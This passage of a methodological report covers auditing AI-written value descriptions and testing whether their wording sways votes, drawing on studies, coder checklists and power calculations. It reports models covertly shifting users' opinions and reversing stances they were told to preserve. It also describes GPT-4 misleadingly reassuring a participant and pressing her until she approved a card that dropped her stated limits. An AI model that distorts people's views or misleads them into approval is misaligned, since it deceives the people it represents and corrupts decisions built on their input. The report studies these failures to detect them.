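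### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* didn't notice that the AI's suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning participants about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

Other experiments found a similar lack of awareness. When Wang and colleagues asked shoppers to rank their sources by helpfulness, the shoppers put the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in 27–28%. In the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, people's opinions of the model did not predict how far their priorities had shifted. Participants in Hong Kong found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer that the participants were unaware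 of its influence. That inference is weaker, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still find it unconvincing.

Telling readers that a text comes from AI doesn't seem to protect them from its influence either. Half of the participants in the trolley experiment believed their advice came from a "moral advisor", and half knew it came from ChatGPT. The advice had statistically indistinguishable effects in the two groups. Those who had followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority but rated it as more plausible.

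One plausible reason general warnings fail is that they don't tell the reader which way a text leans or how far to correct for it. None of these experiments tested a warning on a short description of somebody else's value, where it might work better than it does for people who have already worked the AI's suggestions into their own writing. Until one does, an organiser can't assume that a "written by AI" label solves the problem. She also can't find out by asking voters whether the wording influenced them.

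### Descriptions that groups settle on

The experiments above all studied individuals. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents affect a group's shared language. In each of 40 rounds, members paired up at random and described the same abstract shape in writing. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents from none to 75%.

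When AI agents made up 12.5% of a group, the group agreed on a description somewhat more closely than a group of humans alone, and the agents adapted to the humans. Agreement weakened when agents made up a third or a half of the group. It recovered at 75%, but the humans then adapted to the agents. Even when agents were only a third of the participants, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions.

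The content changed too. In the group with few agents, about 80% of the final expressions compared the shape to an animal or an object, and people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75% agents, only 5% did, and the group had settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The group with few agents had just three agents, which implies about 24 participants, so the particular people who took part may explain some of the contrast.

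The experiment used tangram shapes, which are very different from moral values, and it involved no voting. It is still relevant to consultations with several rounds. Participants who read AI text in the first round may write more like it in the second, which would bring the model's wording into the source statements. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports a similar effect from two experiments on simulated social media, where people who saw AI summaries wrote comments that were more similar to the summaries. An auditor who compares a later description with a later source statement could therefore find a close match only because the participant had picked up the model's wording.

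Chen and colleagues also found that people at first resisted phrases from partners they believed were AI, but adopted them as the phrases became the norm in the group. When one model writes all the descriptions in a consultation, its phrases are the norm from the start.

### What carries over to a vote on values

The default history summaries are the best guide to how much a short description sways people when a model slants it by accident. Their effect of 0.14 standard deviations would raise endorsement from 50% to about 56%, which fits the earlier guess of zero to 10 points from survey research. About 5 points per description is a reasonable planning assumption, with 10 as a bad case.

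AI-written descriptions of values could influence people more or less than the texts in these experiments did. Many descriptions are much shorter than those texts, and voters may read dozens of them, so each has less chance to make an impression. But a voter often has only the description, while participants in the search experiment had twelve other results on the same page. Benefit summaries also had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and many value cards are unfamiliar.

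How long an effect lasts hardly matters for the vote count, although most of this research treats persistence as a test of whether an effect is serious. People vote straight after reading, when any effect is likely to be close to its strongest, so even a shift that wears off within minutes can change the result, which may govern a chatbot for years. A short-lived effect is arguably worse for the legitimacy of the process than a lasting one, because the organisers are then acting on an opinion that the voters no longer hold.

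The effect sizes from conversations, biased assistants and trained persuaders don't apply to a plain description. The two-week persistence in the Hong Kong experiment doesn't either, because it followed a discussion with a chatbot that had a target. The stories in Moral Graph Elicitation are harder to classify, because they favour one value over another and so are closer to advice than to a summary. An organiser who uses such stories shouldn't rely on the 5-point figure and would need to test them separately from the cards.

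## Checking a description against what the person said

The effect of wording on votes can be interpreted clearly only if the wordings being compared state the same value. So an auditor has to compare a description with the source statement before testing how it affects votes. Telling the model to be faithful isn't enough, because models sometimes change a text's meaning even when told to preserve it.

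### Edits that change an opinion

Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues measured such changes in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine models improve Twitter posts, or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They gave the models a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning", along with ordinary requests such as "Improve the following post".

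To score the opinion in a text, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. It then compares the embedding with the average for texts that people had labelled "in favour" and the average for texts labelled "against". The result is a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score averages all five, with more weight on the more accurate ones. If x is the score before editing and y is the score afterwards, then

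bias = y − x

One post said sourly that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly" and ended with a feminist hashtag. It scored 0.704. A Llama model turned it into a proud statement about being "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965. The bias is the difference between the two scores, 0.26.

Each model edited each text 15 times, using three versions of the request. Fifteen edits of one odd post are weaker evidence than single edits of 15 posts, so the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which allows for repeated measurements:

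bias = average bias + effect of original stance + effect of this text + effect of this request + error

They fitted it separately for each model and topic. The average biases were largely similar across models from different companies. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics, including Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. That looks more like a tendency to sound positive than a party preference.

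Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic. The opinions in these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias, so they account for about 17% of the variation in it. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but made other people's posts less favourable. An organiser therefore can't use a model's stated opinion to predict how it will distort descriptions.

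These averages leave out edits that reversed the original stance, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish them. The paper reports the reversals separately, and the table gives the share of edits that were reversals for two of the nine models. The table's first three topics come from Twitter posts and the last two from arguments.

| Topic | Gemma: favour to against | Gemma: against to favour | gpt-5.6-luna: favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to favour |
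|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 17% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 32% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.6% |

Some of these reversals are mistakes by the classifiers, which misjudged about 18% of the human-written posts on feminism. A cheerful tone might also raise the score without changing the opinion. Other reversals are clear to any reader, such as when a post used a hashtag calling abortion murder and the edited version ended with a pro-choice hashtag.

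These rates probably overstate the danger for value descriptions, because many of the posts were sarcastic, some of the requests asked for a "more engaging" post, and most of the models were small. Models can do much better on longer and more explicit texts. In *PeerReveal* (2026), a model compared 1,810 rewrites of scientists' peer reviews by other AI models with the originals. It judged that 91.2% of the rewrites were faithful and 99.4% kept the reviewer's stance. Most failures only dropped a detail, such as a citation. But a source statement is usually less explicit than a peer review, and the detail a description drops may be the participant's only exception.

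*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise essays. Eighty-six students wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers later gave the same drafts and feedback to three models. They used embeddings to measure how far and in what direction each revision moved an essay. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in various directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a shared direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. Embeddings also reflect style, so the size of the shift overstates the change in meaning.

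In one of their examples, a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the comparison, made the conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps", and added a condition.

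### Opinions and values that go missing

A single description of many people is most likely to represent unusual views poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which introduced the DeliberationBank dataset, collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Each participant was also asked whether her opinion differed from most people's. Models then summarised all the opinions on each question, and an automatic judge trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

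People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For scale, the best and worst of the 18 models in the main comparison differed by 0.07 in overall score. When the researchers formed groups at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the lower scores.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored lower too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, but most came from people who had not said they held a minority view. Someone who linked tariffs to conversations about race, for instance, did not see herself as unusual. An auditor looking for neglected minorities should therefore use both methods, because asking people whether they hold a minority view will miss many who do.

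Models may also replace an unusual value with a familiar one. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, gave models 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online advice forum and compared the models' reasons with those of the forum's users. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models favored the values people mention most and neglected the rest. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

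Russo and colleagues studied models giving their own reasons, which is a different task from describing somebody else's. But a model that habitually explains choices in terms of autonomy may also describe an ambiguous interview in those terms. "Informed Autonomy" ranked highest in the moral graph on abortion. That may well be what those participants meant, but an auditor would want to read their interviews before accepting it.

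### Emotion added and removed

Models made the students' essays more emotional. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a standard list of emotional terms and found that the models raised the share of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions typically changed these shares by less than 5%.

An audit of news summaries found nearly the opposite. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from the AI features of three web browsers. The articles supported 83% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. Summaries toned down the anger in 56% of angry articles and added anger to only 2% of the others. They also reduced political bias and negativity more often than they introduced them. They changed fear less consistently,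 reducing it in 21% of fearful articles and adding it to 12% of the others.

The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Someone improving a persuasive essay has a reason to make it more forceful, while someone summarising a news story keeps the facts and cuts vivid language. The original texts also differed, since political news often contains a lot more anger to remove than a student essay about cars.

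The researchers also measured emotion differently. Xia and colleagues used classifiers that judge the tone of a whole text, rather than the share of emotional words, which can rise without any change in tone. Suppose a 100-word paragraph contains five emotional words and a model cuts ten small words such as "I" and "the". The share of emotional words rises from 5% to 5.6%, an increase of 11%, though the model added no emotional words. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% when they revised the essays, so this effect may explain some of the measured increase, but not all of it.

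To write a values card, the model condenses an interview, which should make the text calmer, and then writes something meant to sound worthwhile, which may make it warmer. An auditor should therefore check for both changes. In both studies the models also made the text less personal, which in a value description can mean losing the "I" from statements about the value's limits.

### The "Religious Adherence" card

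Klingefjord and colleagues print the whole interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card, so anyone can compare the two. They chose this interview because a model had rated the participant's first answer the most ideological of all the answers about abortion. Since it is an extreme case, we can't use it to estimate how often such errors happen.

When asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, the participant replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have one. She wrote that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. When GPT-4 asked for a story from her life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant while at college, and that she would have had an abortion. She remembered how scared she was and that she had not fully considered the outcome. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks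 to the Bible for guidance.

The resulting card has ChatGPT "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs". It lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions in line with the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

The participant at first approved the card on one condition: "As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her values and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When it asked whether she was satisfied with the card as written, she said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged.

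The table scores the card from 0 (lost) to 2 (kept).

| Feature | What the participant said | What the card has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Follow the Bible, think of others and consider the full outcome; don't have the abortion | Following one's religion, plus feelings she never mentioned | 1 |
| Strength | A command from God | Help with adhering to beliefs, and a mention of consequences | 1 |
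| Scope | Christians | Any user with religious beliefs | 0 |
| Exceptions | Never encourage another religion | None | 0 |
| Reasons | Life is sacred; the baby has a soul; Jesus is the only way to God | None | 0 |

The method explains some of these losses. It deliberately leaves out verdicts such as "don't do it", and a values card has no place for reasons, so a more lenient auditor might leave reasons out of the score. The loss of scope is harder to excuse, because the participant raised it herself, explained it and repeated it. The missing limit also causes the zeros for both scope and exceptions, so adding up the scores would count the same omission twice. It makes more sense to send a card back if it scores 0 on content, strength, scope or exceptions, whatever its total.

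GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading. The interview had opened with a request for help with how ChatGPT should respond to such questions, and the card went into the moral graph, which is meant to shape how a model treats its users. In the graph's section on religion, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the user's personal conscience and is even further from what this participant said.

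She considered and rejected a policy of helping each user follow their own faith. A designer could argue that this is still the nearest workable policy, because a chatbot with users of every religion can't adopt her value. The designer may be right, and the organisers can propose the policy themselves if they want to put it to a vote.

The error probably also helped the card win endorsements. A Muslim or a Jewish voter could endorse help for users with their own religious beliefs, but would have little reason to endorse a value that includes the claim that their religion is false. A more faithful card might be called "Following the Bible" and begin, "When a Christian faces a hard decision, help them do what the Bible teaches." It would list the feelings of others and the full outcome of the decision, and add that ChatGPT should not encourage people to follow other religions.

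### Why the participant's approval is weak evidence

Organisers should ask participants whether the descriptions of their values are right, since nobody else knows what a participant meant. But people can approve descriptions that don't match what they said.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that this monitoring should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

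People noticed only 47% of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. People noticed more often when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when that rating was 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

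Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. Still, the 69% doesn't carry over to value descriptions. The people in the park were looking at their own pen marks and had no reason to suspect a trick. A participant who receives a card has just explained the value in her own words, and she knows that someone else wrote the card and that she should check it. But a missing exception is subtler than a complete reversal, so it may be easier to overlook.

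Vague and flattering descriptions are also easy to approve. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a description supposedly based on their answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 on average. Every student had received the same text, which Forer had put together from an astrology book. The tendency to accept such descriptions as accurate is called the *Forer effect* or the Barnum effect. Later studies found it stronger when people believe the description was written for them, trust its source and read mostly good things about themselves.

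A values card usually meets all three conditions. Unlike Forer's text, though, it is based on an interview with the participant, so some of her approval must reflect accuracy. To find out how much, an organiser could show each participant two unlabelled cards in random order, her own and one from somebody else in the same scenario. If 95% accept their own card and 30% accept the other, approval is good evidence that the card describes them in particular. If 80% accept the other one, most participants would have approved almost any card.

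Klingefjord and colleagues had no such comparison for their finding that 95% of participants felt well represented by their merged cards.

Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether a description matches what the person said. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and some of them could use a model. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less in their own voice, and their essays were 69% more likely to remain neutral on the question. Yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without it.

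More specific questions than "Does this represent you?" should help. Organisers can ask whom the value should not apply to, when it would be wrong to follow it, and what the description leaves out. They should also treat an objection as stronger evidence than approval, because participants may say yes out of politeness, fatigue or agreement bias, but few invent a reason to say no. The woman in the interview clearly explained the problem with her card, but the questions continued until she gave an answer that could be recorded as a yes.

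### A checklist for coders

Next, people who played no part in writing the descriptions, known as coders, should compare them with the sources. They should read each source and write down its main points before they see the description, because a fluent description can make whatever it omits seem unimportant. They also need the interviewer's questions to tell which ideas the participant volunteered.

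| Feature | Question for the coder | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Are all the main ideas there, and did the participant express every idea in the description? | "Loyalty and blessing" |
| Strength | Is the description as firm or as tentative as the source? | Deleting "perhaps" |
| Scope | Does it cover the same people and situations? | "The user" in place of "fellow Christians" |
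| Exceptions | Does it keep every "only", "unless" and "except"? | Honesty without "go easy" on people in distress |
| Reasons | If it gives reasons, are they hers, and are any missing? | Entitlement to benefits without the saving |
| Tone | Is it warmer, calmer or more vivid than the source? | Eyes that light up |

A description can be more vivid than what the person said and still be faithful. Coders should record any change of tone anyway, because it may affect the vote.

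The wording of the checklist matters as much as the wording of the descriptions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examines checklists that models use to judge summaries of conversations. One revised checklist no longer allowed "a reasonable reading" of what people had said and required the summary to be "clearly implied" by it. The share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. An organiser should therefore settle the wording by trying it on a few practice descriptions, then keep it fixed. If she relaxes the rules after seeing which values fail, she may end up passing the ones she likes.

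Software can help decide where coders should look first. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a check on AI rewrites of scientific abstracts. Software compared 91,953 rewrites with their originals, measuring similarity of meaning, length, and how many numbers and capitalised terms the rewrites kept. Two people then examined 80 of the rewrites. The count of capitalised terms would have flagged the religion card, since "Jesus", "Bible" and "Christian" all appear in the interview but not on the card. Software could just as easily search for lost words such as "only" and "unless".

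Similarity scores are less useful because they largely reflect the topic. In *PeerReveal*, AI rewrites scored 78.4 out of 100 for similarity to the original reviews, but reviews a model wrote from scratch about the same papers scored 62.9.

Coders should read every description if there are only 85 of them, as in Moral Graph Elicitation. With thousands, they can estimate the error rate from a random sample, but the estimate will be imprecise if the sample is small. If they find no errors in a sample of 80 descriptions, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

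### Matching descriptions to sources

Blind matching tests whether a description is still specific to one person. A coder reads one description and five source statements, without having been told which belong together, and picks the statement the description came from. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If coders succeed only 40% of the time, many descriptions have probably become too general to identify one person's value.

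The other four statements have to be similar to the right one, because anyone could match "Religious Adherence" to its source if the alternatives were about doctors and money. Suppose instead that one alternative came from a Muslim who wants ChatGPT to respect every user's faith. Most coders would probably choose his statement, which would show that the card expresses his value better than hers.

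Matching can't replace the checklist, because a description may repeat a memorable phrase from its source and still reverse the meaning. If a card stands for several people, coders should also compare it with each of their statements, because it can fit the first participant and leave out what mattered to the others.

### Measuring agreement between coders

At least two coders should judge each description independently, without knowing how it did in the vote or which values the organisers prefer. Similarly, before Hall and colleagues had three raters judge which side their participants had argued for, they removed the experimenters' remarks and any mention of the original ratings from the transcripts.

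Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two coders check whether 100 descriptions keep the scope of their sources:

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: kept | 80 | 6 |
| Coder A: lost | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 descriptions. But each of them says "kept" 86% of the time, so they would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

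Chance agreement here is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.5. A common rule of thumb is to aim for 0.8 and to distrust results below about 0.67. Of the 20 descriptions that at least one coder marked as "lost", both marked only 8. They should discuss the cases where they disagreed, clarify the checklist and code a new batch. If there are more than two coders or some judgements are missing, an organiser can use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

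High agreement is reassuring only if the coders differ from one another. Two secular coders might both consider "religious beliefs" a fair summary of "Christian beliefs", while a devout coder would immediately see that it isn't. For each kind of value, at least one coder should hold it.

An organiser can use a model as an extra coder to flag unsupported claims, but should leave people to judge how well a summary represents someone's opinion. When Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether news articles supported sentences in the summaries, it agreed with people 94% of the time. Models did much worse on the vaguer question of representation. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the ratings of ordinary models never correlated with people's above 0.4, and a judge trained for the task reached only about 0.48. Using a second company's model as the checker doesn't remove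 the risk of a shared bias, because models from different companies tend to distort opinions in the same direction.

### Comparing errors across groups and values

An average error rate can hide a serious bias toward one side. When gpt-5.6-luna edited posts about feminism, it reversed the position of 19% of the posts against it and 0.9% of those in favour. If half the posts were on each side, the overall rate would be about 10%, which wouldn't show that nearly all the reversals favoured feminism.

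An organiser should therefore break down the errors by value and by group, such as religion, politics, age or first language. Suppose coders find that 12 of 40 descriptions of religious participants' values leave out a limit the person stated, compared with 4 of 40 for the other participants. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 37. This justifies checking the rest of the religious participants' descriptions, though the size of the gap is still very uncertain.

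Coders also need to record the direction of the errors. They can adapt the subtraction that Tsirtsis and colleagues used, by rating how firm or broad a value is in the source and in the description, then taking the difference. The differences will average out near zero if a model makes some values firmer and others weaker at random, but not if it always makes religious values broader.

A difference between groups doesn't prove that the model is biased, because the groups may express themselves differently. The browser summaries toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans and 23% of those that opposed them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the articles expressed each stance. In a consultation, one group may state more exceptions than another, so there is more for the descriptions to leave out. Whatever the cause, the organiser still has to correct the descriptions,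 or that group's values will go to the vote in a form its members didn't choose.

Every corrected description needs to be checked against the source again. Sometimes the organiser won't be willing to put the faithful version to a vote, as might happen with the card about Christians. In that case she should record that she left the value out and why, instead of counting the participant as a supporter of something else.

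## Testing whether the wording moves the votes

Once coders have confirmed that several descriptions of a value are equally faithful, an organiser can run a split-ballot experiment to test whether voters also treat them equally. The experiment gives voters different descriptions at random, and she can run it on a separate group before the vote or as part of the vote itself.

### Setting up the test

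Testing every value would be expensive, so the organiser should start with those whose outcome is uncertain: values near a threshold, values close together in the ranking and, in a moral graph, values whose position depends on one or two edges. A value with 90% endorsement can be tested later if the next closest value has 70%.

She then needs several wordings of each value. If one model writes them all, they will share its tendencies, so some should come from a person or another model. Coders compare each wording with the source statement, and she keeps the ones they find equally faithful as the *alternative wordings* for the test.

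A computer should randomly assign the wording each person sees. In 2010, Fresno County in California failed to make court-ordered changes to the text of two ballot propositions, so its voters read different wording from voters in the rest of the state. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* treats this as a natural experiment. But people in Fresno may differ from other Californians in many ways, any of which could explain a difference in how they voted.

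The test should also include a slanted wording that coders have rejected as unfaithful. If even this wording doesn't change the votes, people probably weren't reading closely, and finding no difference between the faithful wordings is weak evidence that they have the same effect. If it does change the votes, the test can detect effects of that size, though detecting a 20-point shift doesn't prove that it could detect a 3-point one. Some voters should also see the same item twice, to show the organiser how much answers vary when the wording doesn't change.

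### A design for the discipline and curiosity cards

The plain and vivid rewrites of the two cards from Moral Graph Elicitation can form four pairs. Each voter sees one pair, in the context "When motivation is an issue", and says which value would be wiser for ChatGPT to follow. The story has to stay out of this test, because it argues for curiosity. A fifth group sees a slanted discipline card, such as "Make the user stick to a routine, however miserable it makes them." The percentages below are invented:

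| Discipline card | Curiosity card | Voters who choose curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 52% |
| Vivid | Vivid | 52% |
| Plain | Vivid | 57% |
| Vivid | Plain | 47% |
| Slanted | Plain | 72% |

Here, vivid wording adds 5 points to either card. The curiosity card wins when both cards are equally vivid but loses when only the discipline card is vivid. A simple majority decides whether the moral graph gets an edge, so the wording would determine whether this edge is added.

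Comparing the two mismatched pairs with each other requires far fewer voters than comparing either with the plain pair. Vividness helps curiosity in one mismatched pair and hurts it in the other, so the gap between them is 10 points. Detecting that gap reliably takes about 390 voters per pair, while detecting the 5-point gap between the plain pair and either mismatched pair takes about 1,550. But the 10 points combine the effects of both cards, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

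Klingefjord and colleagues left open how far a convincing story can sway participants, so the stories need their own experiment. One group could read the original story, about someone who leaves discipline for curiosity. Another could read an equally well-written story with the opposite change, about someone who tires of half-finished hobbies and learns to see things through. If most people in both groups say that the narrator became wiser, the organiser can't use their answers to determine which value is wiser.

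### Answers that change by themselves

People often change their answer when asked the same moral question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked Americans which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs reappeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered. People changed 10–18% of their answers on the controversial pairs and about 1% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The analysis covers only 19 people in one study and 52 in another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

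These rates measure how often a person departed from her more frequent choice. Any two of her answers to the same pair differ more often than that, because either could be the departure. In the larger study, two answers to the same controversial pair would differ about one time in five.

When an organiser shows each voter two wordings, some voters will change their answer for reasons other than the wording, and the organiser could easily mistake these changes for steering. Suppose 110 of 500 voters change their answer when the wording changes, and 100 of another 500 change it when they see the same text twice. Most of the 110 would probably have changed anyway. To detect steering, the organiser needs to compare how many voters moved in each direction. Without a change of wording, about as many should move towards curiosity as away from it. If 75 of the 110 moved towards it and 35 away, curiosity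 gained a net 40 votes from the new wording, or 8 percentage points.

The noise matters less when each voter sees only one wording, because random changes in both directions largely cancel out in a big group and the usual calculations already allow for them. In a small group, they can decide the result. If an edge in the moral graph passed by 8 votes to 7, as in the earlier example, and each voter had a 13% chance of answering differently next time, a second vote by the same 15 people would remove the edge more than a third of the time.

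Boerstler and colleagues also found that people chose less consistently between two patients when their own standards gave both similar priority. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. Voters who find two values almost equally wise may also be the easiest to sway by changing the wording, although the study didn't test that.

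### How many voters the test needs

The required number depends mostly on the size of the effect the organiser wants to detect. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (a 5% two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% *power*). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who endorse the value under each wording, the number of voters per wording is about

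n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Endorsement under the two wordings | Voters needed per wording |
|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | 9,300 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | 355 |
| 60% and 72% | 240 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of voters.

A consultation with 500 voters, split into two groups of 250, can therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more on a single value. That is larger than the 10 points suggested earlier as a bad case for one faithful description. If the true effect were 5 points, the test would miss it about four times in five. Any significant result would overstate the effect, because a measured gap must be at least 8.5 points to count as significant.

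### Combining many values

Voters usually rate more than one value, so the organiser can combine the results across values. Suppose 500 voters each rate 20 values, and a computer chooses the plain or the vivid wording separately for each voter and value. That gives about 5,000 ratings of each style. If vividness helped every value equally, the combined test could detect an effect of less than 3 points. The effect probably varies across values, and if its standard deviation is 5 points, the smallest average effect the test can detect is about 4 points.

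Combining the values also reduces false alarms. If the organiser ran 20 separate tests and wording had no effect, she should still expect one significant result.

But if vivid wording adds 8 points to half the values and takes 8 from the rest, the average effect is zero even though the ranking may be completely different. So the organiser should also estimate how much the effects vary between values. With 250 voters per wording, chance alone would give the 20 measured gaps a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. If their standard deviation is 6.6, the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly √(6.6² − 4.4²), or 4.9 points. She then knows how large the effects tend to be, but not for certain which values gained.

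### Why one pair of wordings is too few

If 10,000 voters each see one of two discipline cards, one plain and one vivid, and the vivid card wins 4 points more support, the organiser can be confident that it did better than the plain card. But she can't conclude that vividness helped, because people may have liked the image of someone practising before work or disliked an awkward phrase on the plain card.

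Adding more voters won't reduce the effect of such quirks. Suppose they shift a description's endorsement with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between two single descriptions, one in each style, then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points from quirks alone. Comparing the averages of five descriptions in each style reduces this to 1.9 points.

The extra descriptions don't require extra voters. The organiser can show five vivid cards to 300 people each instead of showing one vivid card to 1,500 people. This takes more writing and checking, and she learns less about each card, but she can say something about vivid wording in general.

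### When the test finds no difference

A small enough experiment will nearly always fail to detect steering, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the wording was neutral. Suppose 60% of 250 voters endorse a value under one wording and 62% of another 250 endorse it under a second. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −6.5 to 10.5 points, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

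To support a claim of neutrality, she needs an *equivalence test*. Before collecting any votes, she chooses a margin, the largest effect she is willing to ignore in either direction. The wording passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, endorsement around 60% and no true difference, she needs about 1,650 voters per wording for an 80% chance of passing. With 250 per wording she can't pass, because the interval would be wider than the 10-point range the margin allows.

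The margin should be small enough that wording effects within it couldn't change the result. If value A leads value B by 62% to 58%, wording effects of less than 2 points can't reverse the order, even if they push the two values in opposite directions. Showing that an effect is that small would take over 10,000 voters per wording. Few consultations have that many, so most would do better to report that A and B are too close to rank.

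### How the UK tests referendum questions

Referendums are a public precedent, since the organisers choose a few words that millions of people vote on. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 requires the UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, to publish its views on whether a proposed question is intelligible.

The Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) describes how the Commission tested the referendum question. In interviews and focus groups, people answered the question as if for real and marked any words they found difficult. They then explained what they thought it meant and suggested improvements. The Commission also consulted political parties, would-be campaigners and experts on plain language. The process took about ten weeks and revealed problems that the drafters hadn't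 foreseen. For example, some participants thought that "devolved areas", meaning the subjects on which Wales can make its own laws, were deprived areas. Some also felt that "Do you agree" meant "Do you agree with me?"

The Scottish Government nevertheless proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, Ipsos reports testing this question in late 2012 with 203 people in interviews and 62 in focus groups. Almost everyone understood it, but many, including supporters of independence, thought it was biased towards "yes". In 2013 the Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and voters answered that question in 2014.

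The next disputed question was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" In 2015, researchers tested it in 5 focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. The Electoral Commission (2015) reported that people understood this question too, but some considered it biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and changing the answers to "remain" and "leave", and the 2016 ballot used that version.

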